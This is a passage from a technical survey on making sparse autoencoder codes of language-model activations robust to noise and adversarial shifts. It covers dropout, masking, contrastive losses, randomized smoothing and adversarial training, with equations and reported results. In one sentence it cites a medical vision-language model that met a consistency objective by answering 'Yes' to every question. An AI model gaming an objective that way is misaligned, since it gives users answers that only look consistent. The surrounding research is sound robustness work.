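$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \beta\, \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{drop}} \rVert^2$$

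where $\hat{x}_{\text{drop}}$ is the reconstruction from the corrupted activation and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an auxiliary term, probably the usual one against dead latents. Dropout is not a small disturbance. Zeroing each coordinate with a probability of 0.1 moves the activation by about a third of its length.

With dropout, the dictionary matched more of the directions in a reference collection, and the explanations of its latents covered a wider range of meanings. Reconstruction also improved, surprisingly, even though the loss no longer concentrates on clean activations. The poster reports no loss in interpretability scores, while Pan and colleagues call the latents more interpretable in their abstract. A dictionary with fewer near-duplicates could well have a steadier active set, because near-duplicates are the easiest latents to swap. But none of their metrics compares the code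 of a clean activation with the code of a disturbed one.

### Masking words in the text

Noise can also be added to the text before it reaches the language model. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced each token of the training text with "…" at a probability of 0.3, ran the model on the result, and trained the SAE on the activations.

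Masking was meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs so that the SAE can use fewer active latents. For example, a latent for words starting with S may stay off on certain S-words that have their own latent. Replacing one S-word with another can therefore switch the general latent off. Absorption depends on words that often occur together, and masking breaks up those combinations.

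With masking, the SAE reconstructs the activation of the masked text, whereas in denoising it reconstructs the clean activation. No term in the loss compares the masked and original activations, so masking makes the training data more varied but does not directly train the SAE to keep its code stable.

The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 20, the absorption score (higher means less absorption) rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma, while explained variance fell by 0.9 points on Pythia and 0.4 on Gemma. With heavier masking, at half the tokens, Pythia's absorption score reached 89.6, but explained variance fell from 72.2% to 69.5%. Linear classifiers trained on the latents also did slightly better on eight datasets unlike their training data, by 1.48 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma, although classifiers trained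 directly on the activations still did better.

The gains from masking are less consistent than Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe. On Gemma, masking worsened absorption at L0 values of 80 and 160, and it worsened classifiers that use only a few latents at three of the four sparsity levels. Some of the largest gains came on spurious correlation removal, a benchmark that deletes chosen latents to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. Those gains deserve little weight, because Baker and Li cite an audit in which a perfect set of latents scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on this benchmark.

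### Pulling the codes of neighbouring tokens together

A more direct method gives the SAE pairs of related inputs and penalises differences between their codes. Huang and colleagues do this with paraphrases in a method called pairwise rank stabilization. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) use neighbouring tokens of the same text as ready-made pairs, reasoning that the topic rarely changes from one word to the next, even though the grammar does.

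They designate 20% of the latents as high-level and apply the new loss only to those. The high-level latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own as well as they can, and all the latents together have to reconstruct it in full. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level part of the code at token $t$ of the $i$-th pair in a batch of $N$, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}} \;+\; \text{the same term with the two tokens' roles exchanged}$$

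The numerator rewards similarity between neighbours, and the denominator penalises similarity to tokens from other pairs to prevent collapse. If the high-level code were the same for every token, all the cosines would be 1 and each term of this loss would equal $\log N$. If neighbours had identical codes and unrelated tokens had codes with no latents in common, each term would be lower by nearly 1 in a large batch. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained without such a penalty, which learned to give consistent answers to reworded questions about medical images by answering "Yes" to every question.

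To measure smoothness, the researchers took each latent that was active somewhere in a text and found its largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the distance between the two activations. Lower values mean smoother latents. The comparison is with Matryoshka SAEs, which have the same two-stage reconstruction but not the contrastive loss:

| Model | SAE | Roughness, high-level latents | Roughness, other latents | Roughness, all latents | Explained variance |
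|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-160M | Temporal | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Temporal | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

The loss barely worsens reconstruction. It makes the high-level latents smoother and the others rougher, so smoothness over the whole code hardly changes. The loss is still useful for applications that can ignore the other 80% of the latents, such as a monitor that only detects the topic.

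The negative examples matter for smoothness too. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring codes, the high-level latents on Pythia became 0.07 rougher, making them rougher than the Matryoshka SAE's. The researchers don't explain why penalizing differences would have this effect.

Smooth latents can also stay on too long. When the researchers joined unrelated passages into one text, some latents kept firing in the passages that followed. The researchers suggest this happens because the language model itself retains the earlier context. The loss could also contribute, since it rewards latents that stay on from one token to the next.

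A high cosine similarity also doesn't imply a stable active set. Suppose two codes share one latent with a value of 10, and each also has ten latents with a value of 1 that are inactive in the other. Their cosine is $100/110 \approx 0.91$, but only 1 of the 21 latents active in either code is active in both, a Jaccard index of 0.05. The smoothness measure also uses activations of real neighbouring tokens, so it doesn't measure how the code responds to a much smaller, deliberately chosen shift.

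### Noise on the scores

In Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, noise can enter an autoencoder at the input, before the nonlinearity, or on the hidden code, and the researchers show that many older training methods fit this scheme. Variational SAEs use the second option. The encoder produces a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each latent, draws a random score

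$$s_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

and passes the result to the selection rule. The training loss also includes the KL divergence, a measure of how far each latent's distribution is from a standard normal distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2\right)$$

Noise is meant to limit how much information one latent can carry. Fine distinctions between near-identical latents should disappear first, leaving a dictionary of more general and robust latents.

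Baker and Li found that, by default, the public implementations fix every $\sigma_i$ at 1 and never sample. The KL term then reduces to $\frac{1}{2}\lVert \mu \rVert^2$, and the model is a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty on its scores. In their experiments, after they matched five implementation details, such as the initial scale of the decoder, the model and a TopK SAE with this penalty differed in explained variance by only 0.0003. The penalty doesn't favour general latents either. It is proportional to $c^2$ when one latent represents a component of size $c$, but half as large when two latents with the same decoder direction share the component equally.

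Sampling reduced the explained variance of reconstructions on a one-layer language model from 0.900 to at most 0.329 across the settings with a KL penalty. Removing the penalty raised it only to 0.351. The noise was far larger than the gaps between scores at the TopK cutoff, so it largely determined which latents were active. In one trained model, only 29% of the selected latents would have been in the top 256 without noise, and another 24% had a mean of exactly zero. Encoding the same activation twice produced active sets with a Jaccard index of 0.109, compared with 0.067 for two random sets of that size.

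They then varied the initial noise level and repeated the test with JumpReLU:

| Initial noise $\sigma$ | TopK: explained variance | TopK: Jaccard | JumpReLU: L0 | JumpReLU: explained variance | JumpReLU: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 1 | 270 | 0.921 | 1 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 270 | 0.785 | 0.709 |
| 0.082 | 0.720 | 0.262 | 269 | 0.771 | 0.722 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 331 | 0.635 | 0.553 |
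| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 122 | 0.340 | 0.263 |

JumpReLU kept far more of its active set, probably because each latent has its own threshold, so noise that raises one latent's score doesn't deactivate another. But its sparsity was no longer controlled at high noise levels, and even the weakest noise reduced its explained variance by nearly 14 points.

These experiments are weaker evidence about noise in the activation, which moves the scores of similar latents together. If two encoder rows have length 1 and a cosine of 0.99, activation noise changes the difference between their scores by about $0.14\sigma$, while independent noise on the two scores changes it by about $1.41\sigma$, ten times as much. Baker and Li's SAEs were also unusually dense, with an eighth of the dictionary active on every token. A different hybrid may do better, since *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* reports that its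 hybrid generally outperforms SAEs and variational autoencoders of equal capacity, including on language model activations.

Baker and Li suggest adding noise to the selection decision and training on the expected outcome instead of a single draw. A method from research on robust classifiers also averages over many noisy copies of the input, and uses the average to obtain a guarantee.

### Randomized smoothing

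Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a more stable one by taking a vote. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the smoothed answer can't change for any shift of the input shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

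where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. The reason is that shifting the input by $r$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to the shift, and then $p_A$ falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$ while $p_B$ rises by the corresponding amount. The formula gives the shift at which they meet.

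With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified radius is 0.64. Random noise can therefore give a worst-case guarantee, but the same gap between random and chosen shifts remains. In 2,304 dimensions, this noise has a length of about 24, which is 37 times the certified radius.

The probabilities must be estimated from a finite number of samples. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure, therefore uses a lower confidence bound for $p_A$ and an upper one for $p_B$ in the formula. If the classifier gives the same answer on all 1,000 noisy copies of an input, $p_A$ is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, so 1,000 samples can't certify a radius larger than about $2.75\sigma$ at that confidence level.

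*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used these certificates to test whether an interpretable layer makes a classifier more robust. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as visible features of a bird, and then classifies the image from those concepts alone. The researchers generated images and altered them by shifting the generator's input vector or by flipping concepts inside the generator.

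On images of 200 bird species, a standard classifier generally had higher smoothed accuracy and larger certified radii than the concept bottleneck under shifts of the input vector. Under concept flips, the bottleneck's radius was similar or smaller. On an easier dataset with ten classes, both models were too stable to be distinguished by the test. Smoothing improved accuracy under attack for both kinds of disturbance. In those attacks, the bottleneck was more robust than the standard classifier to shifts of the input vector but less robust to concept flips.

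In their measurements, the number of flipped concepts didn't fully account for how often the predicted class changed. The distance that the predicted concept vector moved tracked that rate more closely. This is some evidence that, for a classifier that reads SAE latents, code stability matters more than an unchanged active set.

### Averaging a sparse code

An SAE's output is a code and not a class, so the natural counterpart of a vote is an average over noisy copies. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, did this for the encoders that turn images into vectors for multimodal models. They encode many noisy copies of the image, scale each vector to length 1 and average them. Let $\hat{S}$ be the score $\frac{1}{2}(1 + c)$, where $c$ is the average cosine between the vectors for the noisy copies and the vector for the clean image. For any attack of length at most $r$,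 the cosine between the averaged vector of the attacked image and the original vector of the clean one is at least

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat{S}) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

provided that $\Phi^{-1}(\hat{S}) > r/\sigma$. If the average cosine is 0.8, then $\hat{S} = 0.9$, and an attack of length $0.5\sigma$ leaves a cosine of at least 0.57. Ordinary encoders score poorly on noisy images, so Xia and colleagues add a small network that removes noise before the encoder and another that adjusts its output. They report much better task performance under strong attacks without retraining the protected models.

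A bound on the cosine isn't enough for a sparse code, as the pair of codes with a cosine of 0.91 showed. Averaging also makes the code less sparse. In the three-latent example with TopK and $k = 1$, suppose $x = (0.9, 0.42)$ and the noise has $\sigma = 0.1$. TopK selects latent 1 on 61% of the noisy copies and latent 2 on 39%, and the averaged code is about $(0.56, 0.36, 0)$. The squared error falls from 0.176 to 0.03, but only because the averaged code uses two latents instead of one. In a large SAE, any latent that is active on even one noisy copy gets a nonzero average. At the noise level where Baker and Li measured a Jaccard index of 0.109, averaging the codes of just two copies would leave about 460 latents active instead of 256.

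In return, the averaged code no longer jumps. If the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average value of a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.88 changes at most about four times as fast as its score.

An SAE's code would stay sparse if a vote kept only the latents that are active on more than half of the noisy copies of an input. Each copy activates at most $k$ latents under TopK, so fewer than $2k$ latents could pass. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies a similar vote to maps of which pixels influenced an image classifier. The method marks each pixel as inside or outside the top K% and then certifies those marks by smoothing.

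But for ReLU and JumpReLU latents, voting over noisy activations gains nothing. The probability that the latent is active on a noisy copy is $\Phi(m_i / (\sigma \lVert w_i \rVert))$, where $m_i$ is its margin. With only two outcomes, the certified radius is $\sigma$ times $\Phi^{-1}$ of that probability, which for an active latent is

$$R_i = \frac{m_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert}$$

The margin already guaranteed this without noise. Under TopK, the vote can differ from the original selection when several latents compete for a place. If three latents tie for one place and each wins a third of the time, the vote keeps none of them.

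Voting is more useful when the disturbance is in the text, where no simple formula links an edit to a latent's score. Suppose we mask each token with probability $q$, as in masked regularization, and record how often the latent is active at a fixed position. If an attacker replaces $r$ tokens, the masked texts are identical whenever the mask covers all $r$ of them, which has probability $q^r$. The latent's probability of being active can therefore change by at most $1 - q^r$. With the 30% masking that Narayanaswamy and colleagues used in training, a single replacement could change it by 0.7, which is enough to overturn any vote. With 90% masking, the vote for a latent that is active on every masked copy would stay the same after up to six replacements, but few latents are likely to stay active with so much of the text missing. Each vote would also take a full pass through the language model.

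## Training against worst-case perturbations

Random noise rarely exposes an SAE to the kind of shift an attacker would choose, so adversarial training uses deliberately harmful shifts instead. At each training step, an inner search looks for the shift within a set length that raises the loss most, and an outer step then updates the weights to lower the loss on the shifted input.

Training against worst-case perturbations is standard for image classifiers, but no published work appears to have trained an SAE on language-model activations this way. Li and colleagues, who attacked existing SAEs, remark that SAEs are trained without a robustness objective. Predictions about how this training would affect an SAE therefore have to rely on mathematics and on experiments with related models.

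### The objective and the training loop

Let $f(u)$ be the SAE's reconstruction when it encodes the activation $u$, and let

$$\ell(x, u) = \lVert x - f(u) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z(u))$$

be the usual loss, with $x$ as the target. The min-max objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x, x) + \alpha \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le r} \ell(x, x+\delta)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and thresholds, $r$ is the radius that limits the attacker, and $\alpha$ sets how much the attacked activations count. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary training. One training step would go as follows:

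1. Take a batch of activations and set $r$, for example at 5% of their average length.
2. Start each shift $\delta$ at a random point inside the ball of radius $r$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, move $\delta$ a fixed distance along it, and pull $\delta$ back to length $r$ if it has left the ball. Repeat about ten times.
4. Hold $\delta$ fixed, compute the mixed loss, update the weights, and rescale the decoder directions to length 1.

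Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the SAE, so with ten steps, SAE training takes about twelve times as much compute. The attack requires no extra language model compute, because the language model has to produce each activation only once.

Taking a single large step instead of ten needs less compute but is risky. In a preliminary experiment for *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, a language model trained against one-step attacks on its token embeddings had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under a ten-step one. The model had learned to make the one-step search fail without becoming robust to shifts in its embeddings.

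SAEs make the search for worst-case perturbations harder because an inactive latent passes no gradient back to the activation. In the worked example with JumpReLU, latent 2 is only 0.004 below its threshold, but a gradient search can't detect this. Li and colleagues had the same problem when they attacked text, so they took gradients from the encoder scores, before the selection rule, and then judged each candidate by the latents it actually switched. The inner search in SAE training could do the same.

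### What the worst shift does to one latent

The worst shift for a single latent can be computed without a search. It points in the direction of the latent's encoder row $w$ or opposite to it, and changes the score by $r \lVert w \rVert$.

Suppose this latent is the only active one, and let $a$ be the value it should have for the best reconstruction. No shift can affect the part of the error perpendicular to the decoder direction; call its squared length $e_\perp^2$. As long as the score stays positive, the worst-case error is

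$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le r} \lVert x - f(x+\delta) \rVert^2 = e_\perp^2 + \bigl(|s - a| + r \lVert w \rVert\bigr)^2$$

Expanding the square gives the ordinary error $(s-a)^2$, a penalty $r^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$ on the length of the encoder row, and a cross term that grows with both the error and the length. Adversarial training therefore acts as a limit on the row's length, and the radius $r$ sets the strength of that limit.

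On an input where the latent should be off, $a = 0$ and the worst-case error along its direction is

$$\max(0,\; s + r \lVert w \rVert)^2$$

This is zero only if the score is at least $r \lVert w \rVert$ below zero, which is exactly the margin that guarantees the latent stays off. Training lowers the score only until it reaches that margin.

Min-max training would not push an active ReLU latent away from zero. If the latent's score is exactly right, the attacker can always add $r \lVert w \rVert$ to it. Switching off a latent weaker than that does less damage, so the worst-case error is the same however close the latent is to zero. With JumpReLU, the attacker can remove the whole value of a latent near its threshold. For example, with $\theta = 0.88$, a row of length 1 and $r = 0.05$, a correct score of 0.95 has a worst-case squared error of 0.0025, while a correct score of 0.92 has one of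 0.85. Min-max training would penalise JumpReLU latents close to the threshold on either side. Because the penalty appears as a sudden step, training would probably need the slope estimate that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use for the L0 penalty.

The formula no longer applies when several latents are active, because one perturbation can't align with every active encoder row at once. If the active set stays fixed and the clean error is small, the worst-case error is about $r^2 \lVert J \rVert_2^2$, where $J$ is the product of the active decoder directions and encoder rows. Training with random noise penalises the sum of the squared singular values of $J$, while training against worst-case perturbations penalises only the largest.

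### Weak features go first

The radius $r$ also determines which features are worth representing. Suppose a feature is absent from nearly all inputs and adds $a$ times its direction to the activation when present. If $a \le 2r$, the attacker can move an activation with the feature and one without it to the same point, where no encoder can tell them apart. Since the feature is nearly always absent, the training loss is lowest when the autoencoder treats that point as an activation without the feature. A latent for the feature then does not reduce the worst-case loss.

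A stronger feature survives at a price. The encoder needs a negative bias to keep the latent off within distance $r$ of every activation that lacks the feature. It also needs a longer row to make up for the bias. The best achievable worst-case error on an input with the feature is then

$$\frac{a\,r}{a - r}$$

With $r = 0.1$, a feature of strength 1 has an error of 0.11, so the squared error is about 1% of the squared strength. At a strength of 0.25, the error is 0.17 and the squared error is 44% of the squared strength. At 0.2, the latent becomes useless. An SAE trained this way would lose faint features, however meaningful they are.

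The closest published experiment is consistent with this. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and recover them through a ReLU. In adversarial training, half of the loss came from inputs perturbed by one gradient step, 10% as long as the average input, and the target was the clean input. In one version, 30 features were strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 were weak (multiplied by 0.2). Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while networks with ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

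But this result was almost inevitable. Given how Elimadi generated the data, the attack radius is roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker could erase or invent any weak feature. In the more informative version, all the features had the same strength, and the adversarially trained networks still dropped more of them, although Elimadi chose the range of sparsity levels because the effect was consistent there. These networks also compress their input, whereas an SAE expands it, so an SAE may drop fewer features because it has spare latents.

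### Clean or shifted target

The objective above compares the SAE's output with the clean activation $x$, but the target could instead be the shifted activation $x + \delta$. An SAE that copies every activation perfectly has a worst-case error of $r$ with the clean target and 0 with the shifted one. The shifted target therefore doesn't reward stability. The SAE does best by following the attacker's shift, using new latents if necessary, and the search mostly finds activations that the dictionary covers badly. Masked regularization doesn't reward stability either, because it also reconstructs the altered activation.

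The clean target teaches the SAE to ignore the shift, but it assumes that the shift carries no meaning. This is reasonable only if $r$ is less than half the distance between activations whose contents differ. Beyond that, one shifted activation can be within $r$ of two clean ones, and the loss trains the SAE to reconstruct it as both. A sensible radius would be larger than the shift a typical paraphrase causes and smaller than half the shift a real change of meaning causes. Nobody has shown that such a radius exists for language models. Reversing a sentence's meaning by changing one word may well move the activation less than thoroughly rewording it does.

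### Attacking the reconstruction or the code

The inner search can maximise the reconstruction error or the change in the code, and the two find different weaknesses. An attack on the reconstruction, like denoising, does little about swaps between latents with nearly parallel decoder directions, because such a swap barely moves the reconstruction. The code, however, moves by 1.41 times the latents' value, and someone reading the active set sees a different latent. For stable codes, the inner search should therefore maximise

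$$\lVert z(x+\delta) - z(x) \rVert^2$$

The expression is at its minimum when $\delta = 0$, so its gradient there is zero and the search must start from a random shift. Training can also reduce the expression by shrinking every latent, so the clean reconstruction loss and the fixed decoder lengths are still needed.

A TopK SAE would be hard to train against this attack. If scores cluster as closely around the cutoff as they do in Baker and Li's SAE, nearly every activation has a perturbation within any useful radius that swaps its active latents, and the search will usually find it. The failure of the global margin loss showed that training can't move every activation away from a tie. Training against the attack would more likely merge similar latents, or lower the scores near the cutoff so that swaps matter less.

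A narrower attack may be more practical. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* concerns language models trained against shifts in their own hidden layers, and it separates untargeted attacks, which raise the loss on good behaviour in general, from attacks that use knowledge of a specific failure. An SAE trainer could likewise protect only the latents that a monitor reads. For a latent $i$ that should be active, the closed form gives the penalty directly:

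$$\max\bigl(0,\; r \lVert w_i \rVert - m_i\bigr)$$

where $m_i$ is the margin. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, this costs almost nothing to compute and needs no inner search. The L0 penalty would still have to keep the threshold from falling.

### Shifting the activation, the embeddings or the tokens

Shifting the activation takes the least compute because the search runs only through the SAE. But many of the shifts the search finds point in directions that no text produces, so the SAE may lose accuracy by learning to resist attacks that can't happen.

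The attacker can also shift the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Elimadi trained language models against this attack in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, limiting each token's shift to 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. If the attack were used on an SAE, each step would need a forward and a backward pass through every layer up to the one the SAE reads, but the search would find only activation shifts that the language model can produce. The shifted embeddings still don't correspond to real text.

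Changing tokens is the most realistic attack, but it takes by far the most compute. When Li and colleagues tried to disrupt a whole code, they ran ten rounds of search at each position and tested 200 candidate texts per round, for a total of 2,000 passes through the language model per position. Elimadi's SAEs for GPT-2 small trained on 300 million activations, so attacking every activation this way would take 600 billion passes. Token attacks are practical for testing a finished SAE, or perhaps for a tiny share of its training data.

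If the shift is applied later than the activation, the SAE may also be able to make it negligible by rescaling. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that when they shifted a network's hidden units by a limited amount, the network made those units very large, so the shift no longer mattered. An SAE can't enlarge its input, because the language model is frozen. But if the attacker shifted the encoder scores instead, the encoder could scale them up and the decoder could scale them back down, unless the decoder directions have a fixed length.

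### Retraining only the encoder

Someone who has already labelled thousands of latents won't want a new dictionary. A method for image encoders called FARE suggests how to avoid one. As *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) explains, FARE freezes a copy of the original encoder and fine-tunes a second copy on attacked images, so that the encoding of each attacked image matches the original encoding of the clean one. The corresponding objective for an SAE with a frozen decoder is

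$$\min_{\text{encoder}}\; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le r} \lVert z_{\text{new}}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2$$

The latents keep their directions and largely keep their labels. Collapse isn't a danger, because an encoder that returned the same code for every input would fail to match most of its targets.

The weakness is that the old codes may be unstable. In the three-latent example with TopK and $k = 1$, the activations $(0.9, 0.449)$ and $(0.9, 0.451)$ are 0.002 apart, but their codes are 1.27 apart. An attacker with a radius of 0.001 can move both activations to their midpoint. Any code the new encoder gives the midpoint is at least 0.64 from one of the two targets. The encoder could reach this minimum only by activating both latents, which $k = 1$ forbids. The new encoder therefore inherits every tie in the old one. Averaging the old codes of several paraphrases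 would give better targets, but they would be less sparse.

### Adversarial training in other sparse models

Two recent papers apply the min-max idea to sparse models simpler than SAEs, and both concern which inputs a model uses. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues, 2026) starts from principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data into a few numbers, called components, and reconstructs the data from them. Ordinary PCA computes each component from all the input variables. The paper's method makes each component use only a few of them by letting an attacker disturb the components during fitting.

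For one component, with encoder weights $\beta$ and a decoder direction $\alpha$ of length 1, the worst case again has a closed form:

$$\lVert x - \alpha\alpha^\top x \rVert^2 + \bigl(|\beta \cdot x - \alpha \cdot x| + \delta \lVert \beta \rVert_1\bigr)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the radius. The expression has the same form as the one for a ReLU latent, except that the sum of absolute weights replaces the row's length, because the attacker may change every input variable by up to $\delta$ instead of being limited by the total length of the change. Penalizing this sum drives individual weights to exactly zero. In an SAE, it would make encoder rows depend on only some coordinates of the activation, which has little value when single coordinates have no meaning.

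The radius takes over the job of the sparsity coefficient. At $\delta = 0$ the method is ordinary PCA. Above

$$\delta_{\max} = \frac{\lVert X^\top X \alpha \rVert_\infty}{\lVert X\alpha \rVert_1}$$

where each row of $X$ is a data point, the best weights are all zero and the component vanishes. Vävinggren and colleagues set the radius to $\delta_{\max}\sqrt{\ln(d)/n}$ for $n$ data points with $d$ variables, which is about 11% of the maximum when both are 500. Since $\delta_{\max}$ grows in proportion to the data, the setting adjusts itself to the scale. SAE trainers could use something similar, because they have to choose $\lambda$ again for each layer.

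On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat with 55,067 markers each, the method reconstructed unseen lines about as well as its competitors and used fewer markers. The competitors ran with default settings, so better tuning could narrow the gap. The researchers say the method aims for sparsity and isn't meant to protect against outliers, so these results don't show resistance to attack.

With several components, one change to the input affects all of them, and the closed form no longer holds. Vävinggren and colleagues avoid this by letting the attacker disturb each component separately, within a range proportional to $\lVert \beta \rVert_1$. This scaling also keeps the encoder from weakening the attack by enlarging its weights. For an SAE, disturbing each latent separately would overstate the effect of an attack. With 50 active latents whose encoder rows are perpendicular and have length 1,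 an input shift of length $r$ moves the code by at most $r$, but separate shifts of $r$ in every latent would move it by about $7r$.

*Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects input variables for a classifier instead. It builds on LassoNet, which adds a direct linear path from the inputs to the output of a neural network and lets the network use a variable only if its weight on that path isn't zero. The adversarial version adds a loss on attacked inputs, computed with a single attack step of length $\rho$ along the gradient. It mixes clean and attacked loss in the same way as the SAE objective.

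On images of digits with misleading colours, adversarial training of LassoNet reportedly improved the reproducibility of the chosen variables by 6.3%, at nearly the same sparsity, and robustness to colour changes by 4.4%. This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training can stabilise a selection. But LassoNet makes one selection for the whole dataset, whereas an SAE makes a new one for every token, and a selection that is reproducible overall could still change under a small shift of one input. The reported 5.3% gain in accuracy on a lung cancer dataset amounts to about one sample, because the dataset has only 87 samples, about 17 of them for testing.

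### Making the language model robust instead

When an attack on the text moves the activation a long way, the language model itself has to become more resistant. Adversarial training of the network predates SAEs for language models. *Feature Purification* (2020) studies networks on artificial data that combine a few hidden features at a time, and argues that ordinary training leaves each neuron with a "dense mixture" of many features on top of the ones it needs. Adversarial training removes these mixtures. Suppose a mixture gives 10,000 perpendicular features a weight of 0.01 each. An input with 20 features of strength 1 and random signs changes the neuron by only about 0.04 through the mixture. But because the mixture has length 1, an attacker who shifts the input along it changes the neuron by the full length of the shift.

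Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed. They briefly tried adversarial training as a way to reduce superposition, but stopped because it was complex and resource-intensive. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* and found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension in toy networks and halved the average interference. They also trained SAEs on ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that at equal sparsity the SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately than those of the standard model.

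The link between robustness and fewer features isn't universal. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features from an SAE's latents. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activity, the effective number is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}$$

so four equally busy latents count as four, and one dominant latent with three faint ones counts as little more than one. They found that adversarial training raised this number on simple tasks with large networks and lowered it on harder tasks or with small networks. Gorton and Lewis's classifier had the hard task of sorting ImageNet photographs, so both results may be right. It is unclear which case a language model resembles. With fewer features, an SAE of a given size has an easier job, and with more it has a harder one.

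*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* reports the only controlled test on a language model. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 small on a billion tokens, once normally and six times against ten-step attacks on the embeddings. An attack raised the loss by 0.362 in the most robust version, compared with 1.642 in the normally trained one. Elimadi then trained SAEs with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 32 on the activations of these two models, using three random seeds for each. The average squared error was 2.65% lower for the robust model (1.1293 versus 1.1601). When each activation was first scaled to the same length, the gap was about 12%.

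The paper doesn't report any attack on the SAE's code, so these figures don't show that the latents resist attack. Both SAEs used BatchTopK, and an SAE can reconstruct clean activations more accurately and still swap latents at every near-tie. The error may also be lower because the robust model represents less. On a task that asks for a year later than the one in the prompt, the robust model's score fell from 0.671 to 0.442, and the score fell steadily as robustness increased across the six versions. On a task about choosing the right name in a sentence, accuracy stayed above 99%. The robust SAE used 1,196 different latents at the relevant positions in these prompts, compared with 1,612 for the standard one. This could be because its codes vary less from prompt to prompt or because the model stores less detail.

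The attack is also much milder than replacing a word. It moved each embedding by at most 10% of the average embedding length, and the embeddings of two different words are usually much further apart. Even if the model's output resists the attack, the activation at the layer the SAE reads may still change, because later layers can correct an earlier disturbance.

Results from image classifiers are another reason for caution. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that adversarial training produces sparser maps of which pixels mattered to the classifier, and that these maps change less when the image is noisy. But the maps can become less stable relative to changes in the classifier's output. Interpretations of a retrained language model also apply only to that model. If the original is the one in use, its latents are as fragile as before.

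## Solving for the sparse code instead of predicting it

All the remedies so far keep the SAE's encoder and try to make it more stable. One could instead discard the encoder after training, keep the dictionary, and search for the best sparse code for each activation. This is solved inference, the older method that SAEs replaced because it takes far more computation. A search can account for the overlap between dictionary directions much better than a one-pass encoder can. But the resulting code isn't necessarily more stable, because its stability depends on which directions the dictionary contains.

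### The lasso and a way to solve it

The usual search problem is the lasso. With the dictionary $D$ fixed and the decoder's bias ignored, it asks for the code

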